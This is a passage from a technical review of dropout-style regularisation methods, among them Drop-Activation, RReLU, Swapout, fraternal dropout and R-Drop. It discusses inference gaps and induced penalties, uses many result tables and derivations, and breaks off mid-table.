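In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues compared Drop-Activation with ordinary ReLUs and with the randomised leaky ReLU (RReLU), an older method that gives negative pre-activations a random slope. They tested eight image classifiers, most of them residual networks or related designs with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table lists test errors in per cent, averaged over three runs.

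| Network | CIFAR-10: ReLU | RReLU | Drop-Activation | CIFAR-100: ReLU | RReLU | Drop-Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.56 | 6.60 | 6.38 | 28.67 | 28.62 | 28.55 |
| ResNet110 | 6.77 | 7.37 | 6.25 | 28.24 | 29.64 | 27.91 |
| ResNet164 | 5.94 | 6.08 | 5.62 | 25.86 | 24.78 | 24.18 |
| PreResNet164 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 4.87 | 23.49 | 23.21 | 22.79 |
| WideResNet28-10 | 3.85 | 4.32 | 3.74 | 18.84 | 19.53 | 18.14 |
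| DenseNet100-12 | 4.73 | 5.06 | 4.38 | 22.66 | 22.59 | 21.80 |
| DenseNet190-40 | 3.91 | 3.84 | 3.51 | 17.28 | 18.58 | 16.80 |
| ResNeXt29 | 3.95 | 4.56 | 3.95 | 18.56 | 18.65 | 17.65 |

Drop-Activation reduced the error in 15 of the 16 comparisons and left it unchanged for ResNeXt on CIFAR-10. The average reduction was about 0.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on CIFAR-100. The largest reduction was for ResNet164 on CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 25.86% to 24.18%. Some of the other reductions, such as the one for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, were smaller than the variation between runs.

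On ImageNet, Drop-Activation reduced ResNet34's error from 26.07% to 25.85% and SENet50's from 23.39% to 23.18%. Liang and colleagues used it only in the last two stages of these networks, because networks tend to underfit ImageNet. It also mostly gave small improvements on house numbers and handwritten characters, although DenseNet's error on the characters rose slightly, from 8.81% to 8.90%.

Drop-Activation also helped when combined with data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. Adding it to AutoAugment, which searches automatically for useful alterations, reduced ResNet164's error on CIFAR-100 from 21.12% to 20.39%. The extra random numbers slowed training, raising ResNet164's time per batch from 0.151 to 0.223 seconds.

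For ResNet164 on CIFAR-100, Drop-Activation slightly raised the training error and lowered the test error. Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation of implicit parameter reduction. The result shows that the method reduces overfitting, but a penalty on weight size could produce the same pattern. They don't report how far any trained network was from its linear counterpart.

The results also provide little evidence about ordinary dropout, because the comparisons don't include a network with dropout in place of Drop-Activation. The WideResNet already used dropout with q = 0.3, and adding Drop-Activation still reduced its CIFAR-100 error from 18.84% to 18.14%. One possible explanation is that the two methods act on different units.

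### Compatibility with batch normalisation

All eight of these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and variance. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, and after training it uses stored averages of them. Activation noise increases the variance during training but is absent afterwards, so the stored variance can differ from the actual variance.

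Liang and colleagues calculated this mismatch for a weighted sum of units whose pre-activations are independent standard normal variables. At q = 0.05, the variance at test time is 0.94 times the variance during training, and the ratio stays above 0.8 for every q. They also measured the ratio in ResNet164 on CIFAR-100, after the second of the network's three stages, where it settled close to 1 by the end of training. They conclude that Drop-Activation works well with batch normalisation, whereas dropout does not.

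The small value of q accounts for much of this. Under the same assumptions, ordinary dropout at q = 0.05 has a ratio of 0.93, almost the same as Drop-Activation. The methods differ much more at q = 1/2, where the ratio is 0.82 for Drop-Activation and 0.41 for dropout.

The variance calculation is also an independent check on Property 1. The difference between the training and test-time variances is the variance that the noise adds, averaged over the inputs. In Liang and colleagues' result, this difference is q(1 − q)/2 times the sum of the squared weights, with no cross terms. The corrected penalty gives the same value, since the average of z² over a standard normal distribution is 1 and negative values of z contribute half of it. Property 1 would add a cross term for every pair of units, so the two results in the paper contradict each other unless those terms cancel.

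### Randomised leaky ReLU and the missing control

Drop-Activation adds noise to a ReLU network during training and replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.05 at test time. To separate the effects of these two changes, one would also need to train a network with a fixed leaky ReLU of that slope. Liang and colleagues don't report this control, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from the noise.

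Earlier work on RReLU shows why this matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolution Network* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compared RReLU with fixed leaky ReLUs on an older type of network without residual connections, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and plankton images from a machine learning competition. For the plankton images, the paper reports the log-loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the correct class.

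| Activation function | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Plankton log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12.45% | 42.90% | 0.773 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 12.66% | 42.05% | 0.760 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.18 | 11.20% | 40.42% | 0.739 |
| RReLU, test-time slope 0.18 | 11.19% | 40.25% | 0.729 |

A fixed slope of 0.18 accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the ReLU on CIFAR-10, over nine tenths of it on CIFAR-100, and about three quarters on the plankton images. Xu and colleagues suggest that the randomness helped more on the plankton images because that training set was smaller and the network larger. Drop-Activation's test-time slope of 0.05 lies between 0.18, which helped a lot, and the other fixed slope they tried, which was smaller and hardly helped, so it is hard to guess what a fixed slope of 0.05 would have done in Liang and colleagues' networks.

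The penalty that RReLU induces has the same form as Drop-Activation's. If an inactive unit multiplies its pre-activation by a random slope, the penalty on the last hidden layer for the squared loss is

(variance of the slope) × Σ_j |w_j|² z_j²

again summed over the inactive units. In Drop-Activation the slope is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q), or 0.0475 at q = 0.05. Liang and colleagues drew RReLU's slopes uniformly from the range between 1/8 and 1/3, which gives a variance of about 0.0036. RReLU's penalty is therefore about 13 times weaker for the same weights and pre-activations. Its average slope is 0.23, so its test-time activation function is closer to the identity than Drop-Activation's.

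Sources define RReLU differently. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, describes it as dividing negative pre-activations by a random number, with a recommended range of 3 to 8. The slopes then also lie between 1/8 and 1/3 but are not uniformly distributed. Xu and colleagues divide by 5.5 after training, which gives a slope of 0.18, slightly less than the average training slope of 0.20.

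In Liang and colleagues' experiments, RReLU did worse than Drop-Activation in all 16 comparisons, and worse than the plain ReLU in 11 of them. They conclude that the similarity between RReLU and Drop-Activation doesn't lead to similar performance. Drop-Activation's stronger penalty could explain the gap, but so could the difference in average slope. RReLU's average slope of 0.23 might itself harm these networks, even though a slope of 0.18 helped Xu and colleagues' older ones. A fairer test would keep the average slope at 0.05 and vary only the strength of the noise.

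### Other random activation functions

Randomly switching between two activation functions doesn't generally push a network towards linearity. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, choosing at random between ReLU and SiLU for negative pre-activations. They did this to get the benefits of ReLU without its training problems, rather than to reduce overfitting. ReLU outputs many exact zeros, which reduces the computation needed to run a trained model, but it passes no gradient back when its pre-activation is negative, which can slow learning. Using SiLU some of the time lets some gradient through, and they switched entirely to ReLU for the last 5% of training.

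The best 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a validation loss of 1.992, compared with 2.043 for a model that used ReLU throughout and 1.974 for one that used SiLU throughout. Random activation functions can thus be useful for reasons unrelated to a penalty on nonlinearity.

The two-alternatives formula shows how this noise differs from Drop-Activation. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues calculate that ReLU and SiLU never differ by more than about 0.28, and the difference fades when the pre-activation is far from zero. At a pre-activation of −10 they are almost equal, so switching between them adds almost no variance. Under Drop-Activation with q = 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 1, the same unit would add 4.75 to the penalty. So the pressure towards linearity comes from using the identity as the alternative, not from the randomness itself.

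Lomeli and colleagues also tried choosing randomly between the identity and zero, with the identity more likely for larger pre-activations. The average output is then exactly SiLU, much as the random choice behind GELU averages to GELU. They report only that this "does not work very well" in preliminary experiments. The result isn't direct evidence against Drop-Activation, because the noise here also affects positive pre-activations, which Drop-Activation doesn't change.

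*Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more closely related method, which drops pre-activations with a probability that depends on the range they fall in. It would be the same as Drop-Activation if it never dropped positive pre-activations, and dropped negative ones with probability 1 − q without rescaling the rest. Park and colleagues use their method against plasticity loss, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new tasks as training goes on. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that the method makes a network behave more like a deep linear network, which does not have this problem. Noise that favours linearity is therefore used here to help a network keep learning, rather than to reduce overfitting.

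### Swapout

*Swapout* (Singh, Hoiem and Forsyth, 2016) earlier applied a similar idea to larger parts of a network. In a residual block that computes F(X) from its input X, Swapout gives each unit two independent random switches, one for X and one for F(X), so the unit outputs 0, X, F(X) or X + F(X). A simpler variant, SkipForward, gives each unit one random switch that selects either X or F(X), so it would be the same as Drop-Activation if F were just a ReLU.

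Singh and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using 20-layer networks with 1.09 million parameters and the same schedule of noise levels for all the random methods.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Residual network without these methods | 6.54% |
| SkipForward | 6.11% |
| Stochastic depth | 5.99% |
| Dropout | 5.87% |
| Swapout | 5.68% |

SkipForward, which replaces a block's output with its input, reduced the error, but less than the other kinds of noise did. If a linear output layer followed directly and the loss were squared, SkipForward would penalise the squared difference between F(X) and X in each unit, which is the block's distance from the identity. Swapout would penalise the squares of X and F(X) separately because its switches are independent, so its penalty would be on size, like dropout's.

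On this benchmark, the two methods whose noise penalises size in each unit did better than the one that penalises distance from the identity. This is only weak evidence against a special benefit from penalising that distance, because the differences are small, the networks don't meet the conditions for the exact formulas, and a block with several layers can be far from the identity even if it is linear.

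Swapout's error of 5.68% comes from averaging the predictions of 30 noisy passes through the network, while the test-time network had an error of 6.43%. When both switches were on with probability one half throughout the network, the errors were much further apart, at 6.69% for the averaged predictions and 10.36% for the test-time network. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to batch normalisation, which stores variances that include the noise, and to the random sums passing through later ReLUs.

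## The gap between the average noisy output and the test-time network

People often describe the test-time network as an average of all the thinned networks. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) also does this, and derives the description for a linear function of the inputs. The description is correct in the linear case, given the right scaling, because the average of Wh + b over the noise is W times the average of h, plus b.

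The average output of a nonlinear function can differ from its output at the average input, which is why some of the earlier ReLUs had an inference gap g. For a single ReLU with noise on its inputs, this gap is never negative, because its graph only bends upwards. In deeper networks, negative weights can make the gap negative, and the gaps of different units can cancel.

The gap g is zero in every linear network, so it seems to be a better measure of nonlinearity than the variance of the noisy output. The gap also matters in practice if the average is the better predictor, because using the test-time network then saves computation but loses some accuracy.

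### Linear and logistic units

*Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2013) shows that the test-time network gives the exact average of the noisy outputs when the network is linear, but that its output is related to a different kind of mean when the units are logistic.

A logistic unit with pre-activation z outputs σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which can serve as a probability. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. To get the normalised geometric mean of a unit's noisy outputs, we take the geometric mean of the outputs and the geometric mean of one minus the outputs, and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. The rescaled mean of the outputs is exactly σ of the average pre-activation, because the odds σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)) equal e^z, and the geometric mean of e^z is e raised to the average of z.

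Suppose the noise makes a sigmoid unit's input z either 0 or 4 with equal probability. The unit then outputs 0.5 or 0.982, and the ordinary average is 0.741. The normalised geometric mean of the outputs is 0.881, which equals σ(2), the output of the test-time unit. The test-time unit computes the geometric mean exactly, but the inference gap is still 0.741 − 0.881 = −0.14.

Baldi and Sadowski approximate the average output layer by layer, a method they develop further in *The dropout learning algorithm* (2014). At each layer, they replace the average output with the normalised geometric mean, which equals σ of the average pre-activation. The average pre-activation is a weighted sum of the average outputs of the layer below. The replacement is the only approximate step, and they derive bounds and estimates for its error.

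The same identity holds for a softmax layer, the usual output layer of a classifier, which turns several pre-activations into probabilities that add up to 1. If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the test-time classifier therefore gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the noisy predictions. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and for this loss

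averaged loss = loss of the normalised geometric mean − log Z

where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all classes before rescaling. Z is 1 if every mask gives the same probabilities, and less than 1 otherwise. In the example it is 0.796, so −log Z is 0.23. This term is a penalty on disagreement between masks, much like the variance under the squared loss. It can be large even when the test-time network represents the geometric mean perfectly.

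### ReLU networks with every mask enumerated

With several nonlinear layers, the test-time network no longer matches either mean exactly. Cho (2013), in another paper called *Understanding Dropout*, argued informally that the approximation should work well where activation functions are nearly linear, so that piecewise linear functions such as the ReLU suit dropout.

Warde-Farley and colleagues measured this gap in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs and one logistic output unit, small enough to compute the output for all 2²⁰ (about a million) masks. The seven two-class tasks were four pairs of MNIST digits, two pairs of forest types and an artificial task. For each task they trained 50 networks with different settings, then compared the test-time network with the normalised geometric mean over all masks. The difference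 in test error was not statistically significant on any task. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean never changed the test error by more than 0.75 percentage points.

Because the output unit is logistic, taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the unit's pre-activation. The experiment therefore tests whether the inference gap moves that pre-activation across zero, which would change the predicted class. Even a large gap could leave the prediction unchanged on examples that the network classifies confidently. The result shows that the gap did little harm to accuracy in these tiny networks, but it doesn't show that the gap was small.

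In a second experiment, Warde-Farley and colleagues tested whether dropout is useful because it produces good average predictions. In "dropout boosting", each step still draws a mask and updates only the corresponding thinned network, but the update is meant to reduce the loss of all the thinned networks' combined prediction. They trained 50 larger networks on MNIST with this method, 50 with ordinary dropout and 50 with neither, using matching settings. Ordinary dropout consistently improved on the networks trained with neither, but dropout boosting did not improve on them significantly.

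Dropout boosting keeps the loss of the geometric mean from the formula above but leaves out −log Z. Its failure suggests that dropout's benefit depends on penalising disagreement between masks rather than on training a good average. The evidence is not conclusive, because dropout boosting also changes the noise in the gradient steps and because Warde-Farley and colleagues used the test-time network to approximate the combined prediction.

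### Expectation-linear layers

Ma and colleagues call a layer *expectation-linear* on a set of inputs if its inference gap is zero for every input in the set, meaning that its average output over the masks equals its output with the average mask. They point out that this condition is very strong, since for smooth activation functions it essentially requires the layer to be linear on the set, apart from a constant. They therefore also define a weaker version, in which a layer is δ-approximately expectation-linear if the size of its gap, averaged over the distribution of inputs, is less than δ.

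Their first bound covers a single layer. It says that the average gap is at most 2BC, where

- B is an upper bound on the layer's slope, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small change in its input
- C is the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the layer is exactly expectation-linear, measured after applying the mask that makes the distance largest

Moving an input to that nearest point changes the average output and the test-time output by at most BC each. The two outputs are equal at that point, so they differ by at most 2BC at the original input.

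For example, a ReLU with one input x, a weight of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs max(0, x − 1). Ma and colleagues use the original form of dropout, which doesn't rescale surviving units, so with q = 1/2 the input becomes 0 or x. For any x between 0 and 1, the unit outputs zero under both masks and in the test-time network, so it is expectation-linear there. At x = 1.2, it outputs 0 or 0.2 under dropout, with an average of 0.1, while the test-time unit outputs max(0, 0.6 − 1) = 0, so the gap is 0.1. The slope bound B is 1 and the distance C is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.4.

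### How the bound grows with depth

For a network with L layers, Ma and colleagues assume that each layer is δ-approximately expectation-linear and has a slope of at most B. The average value of the mask is at most γ, which for ordinary dropout is 1 − q. They also assume that the variance of each layer's output over the noise is at most σ² on average (σ here is a standard deviation, not the logistic function). They build up the bound Δ one layer at a time:

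Δ for L + 1 layers = δ + Bγσ + Bγ × (Δ for L layers)

The term δ is the new layer's own gap. The next term, Bγσ, allows for the scatter of the noisy values entering the new layer, since the average of a function can differ from the function of the average. The last term is the gap already present below, which the new layer can amplify by at most Bγ. Starting from Δ = δ for one layer, this gives

Δ = (Bγ)^(L−1) δ + (δ + Bγσ) × (1 − (Bγ)^(L−1)) / (1 − Bγ)

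If Bγ is below 1, the bound levels off at (δ + Bγσ)/(1 − Bγ) as the network gets deeper. If Bγ is exactly 1, the fraction becomes L − 1 and the bound grows linearly with depth. If Bγ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The values for δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 are as follows.

| Bγ | 2 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 112 | about 115,000 |

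The product Bγ limits the slope of each layer in the test-time network. Srivastava and colleagues had found that capping the size of the weights was especially useful with dropout, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the cap may help by keeping the gap small.

However, the bound is a poor measure of nonlinearity. A linear network has δ = 0 and no inference gap at any depth, but with σ = 0.1, Bγ = 1 and ten layers, its bound is still 0.9 because the scatter term doesn't disappear. So a large bound could just mean that the outputs vary a lot, although a small bound does guarantee a small gap.

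### The penalty on the gap

Ma and colleagues then add a penalty to the training loss. Its exact form is λ times the average of |g|² over the training examples, where λ sets the strength. This exact penalty is zero for any linear network. Computing it would require averaging over all the masks, so in practice they use a one-sample version. For each example, they penalise |N − F|², where N is the network's output with one random mask and F is its output without noise.

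The two versions penalise different things. As in the formula for the induced penalty, the average squared distance splits into a variance and a squared gap:

one-sample penalty, on average = Var(N) + |g|²

The variance is usually nonzero in a linear network. For the earlier network with two hidden ReLUs, which acts linearly on the input (2, 1), the exact penalty is zero but the one-sample penalty averages 18. The method Ma and colleagues tested therefore penalizes more than the inference gap.

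If the loss is squared and g is zero, adding the one-sample penalty amounts to stronger dropout. The induced penalty already contains the variance once, so the total becomes (1 + λ) Var(N). For dropout on the last hidden layer with q = 1/2, setting λ = 1 has the same effect on the averaged loss as raising q to 2/3. The experiments used cross-entropy, for which this equivalence isn't exact, but any improvement could still come from the penalty acting like stronger dropout. Ma and colleagues mostly kept the settings of Srivastava and colleagues and tuned λ, and they didn't compare their results with those from a higher dropout rate.

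The table lists their test errors in per cent, each the mean of five runs. "Averaged" means the average prediction over 100 noisy passes, and "cap" means a limit on the size of the weights.

| Data and hidden layers | Test-time, no penalty | Averaged, no penalty | Test-time, with penalty | Averaged, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 logistic | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 ReLU | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
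| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 ReLU, cap | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| MNIST, 3 × 2,048 ReLU, cap | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, 2 × 4,096 ReLU, cap | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MNIST, 2 × 8,192 ReLU, cap | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, cap | 12.82 | 12.16 | 12.20 | 12.21 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional, cap | 37.22 | 36.01 | 36.25 | 36.10 |

The penalty reduced the test-time network's error in every case, by 0.62 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100.

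### A better function or a better approximation

The penalty could have helped in two ways. Training might have found weights whose average prediction is better, or it might have left the average no better but made the test-time network match it more closely.

The CIFAR results suggest that the penalty brings the test-time network closer to the average noisy output. On CIFAR-10, averaging 100 noisy passes of a network trained without the penalty gave an error of 12.16%, slightly better than the 12.20% of the test-time network trained with it. The penalty didn't improve the averaged predictions, whose error rose from 12.16% to 12.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.01% to 36.10% on CIFAR-100. The penalty thus let a single pass achieve most of what averaging 100 passes could already achieve without it.

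The MNIST results are less clear. The averaged predictions again hardly changed, but with the penalty the test-time network did better than the average in five of the six cases. Matching the average more closely can't explain this by itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that 100 passes may be too few to estimate the average well. The differences may also be too small to need much explanation, since they are at most 0.05 percentage points, or five test images.

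When Ma and colleagues increased λ from 0.1 to 10, the measured gap on CIFAR kept shrinking but accuracy did not keep improving, so the smallest possible gap is not the best target. They also derive bounds on how much the fit to the training data suffers when the gap must stay below a given size. The fit suffers little when the predictions are either almost certain or almost uniform.

The proof for almost certain predictions leaves the hidden layers unchanged and shrinks the output weights until the gap is small enough. This makes the predictions less confident but doesn't make the hidden layers more linear. A smaller inference gap therefore isn't evidence of a more linear network unless one also checks the scale of the outputs.

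### Dropout distillation

If the average is a better predictor than the test-time network, another option is to train a second network to imitate it. Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder proposed this in 2016 and called it dropout distillation. The first network doesn't change, so any improvement over its test-time version comes mainly from a better approximation of the average.

Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network made entirely of convolutional layers.

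| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time network | 11.18% | 35.50% |
| Dropout distillation | 10.81% | 35.07% |
| Test-time network, trained with the penalty | 10.86% | 35.10% |
| Average of 100 noisy passes, no penalty | 10.58% | 34.43% |

Distillation and the penalty improved accuracy by almost the same amount, and neither matched the accuracy of the average noisy output. This fits the view that the penalty mainly improves the test-time network's approximation of that average. However, Ma and colleagues note that their CIFAR-100 errors for distillation were around 3% worse than the published ones.

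*Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence* (2018) also trains a second network on the mean of many noisy predictions, but does so to make that network's confidence better match its accuracy.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Averaging noisy passes after training is known as Monte Carlo dropout. Srivastava and colleagues had already used such averages, and *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the method its statistical justification. It interprets the masks as samples from an approximate probability distribution over weights, so the average over masks is the natural prediction, and the test-time network approximates that average.

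The method is still used, often to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) applies it with q = 0.125, after a search in which accuracy was highest for rates between 8% and 18%. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops ways to estimate the mean and variance over masks with less computation.

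The average may not always be the better predictor. In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) argue that the test-time network is the model dropout trains, not an approximation to another one. They reason that the averaged cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on the loss of several predictors that share the same weights, including the ordinary average and the normalised geometric mean, so reducing it doesn't single out either of them. The bound is tighter when predictions vary less between masks, and exact for a network without noise.

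This argument assumes that removing the noise leaves the average prediction unchanged. The inference gap violates that assumption, as Melis and colleagues acknowledge, so they rely on experiments for this part. They lowered a trained language model's dropout rate step by step without retraining. Its loss on the training text fell steadily, from 2.878 at the original rate to 2.731 with no dropout, so the test-time network fitted the training data best.

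Averaging did help on new text. Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. On the validation part of Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the test-time network had a perplexity of 60.9. Averaging the probabilities over masks gave 58.5 at the training dropout rates and 57.3 at four fifths of those rates. The improvement came from rare words, while predictions for common words got slightly worse.

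Melis and colleagues suspected that averaging simply makes predictions less confident. To test this, they divided the test-time network's softmax pre-activations by a constant chosen on the validation data, which also lowers confidence. The network's perplexity fell to 57.5, close to the 57.1 of the best average with the same adjustment. Most of the advantage of averaging on this task therefore didn't depend on the details of the thinned networks. On MNIST, where such smoothing isn't needed, the test-time network had a cross-entropy of 0.070, better than the ordinary average's 0.100.

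Other results for recurrent networks conflict. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) reports better performance on several language tasks from averaging relatively few noisy passes than from the test-time network. Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Fraternal Dropout*, found the opposite on Penn Treebank. Their test-time network had a validation perplexity of 60.7, against 66.2 for the average of 10 passes and 64.4 for the average of 50. The average's perplexity was still falling as they added passes, so part of the disagreement may come from the number of passes.

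### Fraternal dropout

Żołna and colleagues proposed fraternal dropout, which runs the network on each example with two independent masks, averages the two losses and adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two outputs before the softmax. If N₁ and N₂ are these outputs, the average of |N₁ − N₂|² is 2 Var(N), because both vary independently around the same mean.

This penalty doesn't involve the test-time network, so it doesn't include the inference gap. Żołna and colleagues prove that the penalty is at most four times the one-sample penalty of Ma and colleagues. The formulas above give a tighter bound of twice the one-sample penalty, since 2 Var(N) is at most 2(Var(N) + |g|²).

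Three small cases show how much the penalties can differ. The first two, the network with two hidden ReLUs and the single ReLU with inputs 1 and −1, appeared earlier. The third is a squaring unit with an input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. With q = 1/2 and rescaling, dropout makes its pre-activation either −1 or 1, so it always outputs 1, but the test-time unit outputs 0.

| Case | Exact gap penalty | One-sample penalty, on average | Fraternal dropout penalty, on average |
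|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden ReLUs, dropout on the hidden layer | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| One ReLU, dropout on the inputs | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Squaring unit, dropout on the input | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fraternal dropout doesn't penalise the squaring unit, which has an inference gap, but it heavily penalises the network in the first case, which acts linearly. If fraternal dropout helps, it must be for some reason other than directly penalising the gap, although reducing the variance may often reduce the gap too.

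The penalty helped somewhat in language modelling. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the test perplexity fell from 65.8 to 64.1. On Penn Treebank it fell from 57.3 to 56.8, or from 58.8 to 58.0 without a final fine-tuning stage. The Penn Treebank result is less impressive when compared with ten baseline runs without fine-tuning, which had an average perplexity of 58.32 and a best of 58.05. Żołna and colleagues also changed the batch size and trained for longer before switching to a different optimisation method, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

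They then compared fraternal dropout with the one-sample penalty in more than 400 runs with random settings. The best run of each method had a validation perplexity of 59.4. The top five runs averaged 59.6 with fraternal dropout and 60.1 with the one-sample penalty. Fraternal dropout beat the baseline in 14 of 203 runs, and the one-sample penalty did so in 6 of 208. Leaving the gap out of its penalty did fraternal dropout no apparent harm. This agrees with the suggestion by Melis and colleagues that both methods may work partly by reducing the variance of predictions.

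### R-Drop

*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also runs each example through the network with two masks. Its penalty compares the two sets of predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is averaged over both directions and multiplied by an adjustable weight α. When the two predictions are close, the KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared difference, so R-Drop also penalises variance between masks.

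"R-Drop: Regularized Dropout for Neural Networks" presents its method as a way to reduce the inconsistency between training and inference. Its theorem covers a linear model followed by a softmax. If the average KL divergence between the output distributions under different dropout masks is at most ε, the induced penalty, which is the difference between the averaged noisy loss and the test-time loss, is at most a constant times √ε. Before the softmax, a linear model's average noisy output equals its test-time output, so the theorem is about how the scatter of the noisy outputs affects the loss rather than about nonlinearity.

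The improvements were much larger than those of the earlier methods. On a small German–English translation task, a transformer's score rose from 34.64 to 37.25 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations (higher is better). The average over eight small translation tasks rose from 32.44 to 34.68. Using two masks per example without the KL penalty gave only 34.93 on the German–English task, so the penalty produced most of the gain. The paper's own implementation of fraternal dropout scored 35.04.

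A better approximation at test time seems unlikely to explain all of R-Drop's gain here. Averaging the predictions of six separately trained dropout models gave 36.92, below the 37.25 of a single model trained with R-Drop. The most direct test would be to average many noisy passes of the baseline model, as Ma and colleagues did, but Liang, Wu and colleagues don't report this. If that average stayed well below 37.25, training with R-Drop must have produced a better function.

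As with the gap penalty, weighting agreement too heavily reduces accuracy. The German–English score was 36.05 at α = 1, peaked at 37.25 at α = 5 and fell to 36.95 at α = 10. When Liang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 84.20% at α = 0.1 to 84.48% at α = 0.5, then fell to 82.27% at α = 1.5.

In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues proposed attention penalties that also penalise differences between passes. These penalties are closer to the one-sample penalty of Ma and colleagues than to R-Drop. They don't single out nonlinearity either, since noise changes the output of a linear layer too.

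## What dropout penalises in a network that is already linear

Linear models are a simple test of the claim that dropout penalises nonlinearity. Their identity gap, inference gap and curvature are all zero, so if dropout changes what a linear model learns, it must be penalising something else.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts y with a weighted sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, so it amounts to a network without hidden layers. For dropout on the inputs and the squared loss, the last-layer formula applies with inputs in place of hidden units. Averaged over the training examples, it gives

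induced penalty = q/(1 − q) Σ_j m_j β_j²

where m_j is the average of x_j². Unlike weight decay, this penalty scales each squared coefficient by the size of the feature, as in this example with q = 1/2:

| | Mean square m_j | Weight β_j | Squared weight | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |

The features contribute equally to the predictions, and dropout penalises them equally. If we record feature 2 in a unit ten times larger, its weight must rise to 2 to give the same predictions. Its weight decay penalty then rises a hundredfold, but its dropout penalty stays at 4. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) describe this as ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) on features rescaled to the same size, a rescaling that some statistical software does by default. *Singular-limit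 analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) derives the same weighted penalty for a linear model that writes each coefficient as a difference of two squares.

Dropout's effect on the solution depends on how the features overlap. If all features are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the training set, dropout multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 1 − q, however large the training set is. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) gives an example in which this shrinkage keeps the estimates from converging to the true coefficients, even as the data become arbitrarily precise.

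Suppose that two inputs are always equal and that the target equals either of them. Any two weights that add to 1 fit the target perfectly, but dropout with q = 1/2 gives each input a weight of 1/3. The total of 2/3 is larger than the 1/2 that a single input would get, because two independently dropped inputs give a less variable sum. Dropout therefore changes the solution considerably even though the model has no nonlinearity to remove.

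### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum z into a probability p = σ(z) for one of two classes. If we treat z as the output and σ as part of the loss, the model is still linear. With a label y of 0 or 1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^z) − yz. Wager and colleagues point out that the label appears only in the term yz, whose average the noise doesn't change. Writing z̃ for the noisy sum, the penalty is

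induced penalty = average of log(1 + e^z̃) − log(1 + e^z)

This is the −log Z term from the discussion of logistic units. Since it doesn't involve the labels, we can also estimate it from unlabelled data. Wager and colleagues did this for several document classification tasks and consistently got better results than with ordinary dropout training.

To make the penalty easier to interpret, they approximate it using the second derivative of log(1 + e^z), which is p(1 − p):

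induced penalty ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(z̃)

Averaged over the training set, this becomes

½ × q/(1 − q) × Σ_j β_j² × (average of p(1 − p) x_j²)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2, and falls towards zero as the prediction becomes more certain. It measures only the curvature of the loss, since z is linear in the inputs.

The table compares the approximation with the exact penalty at q = 1/2.

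| Terms β_j x_j | p | Exact penalty | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
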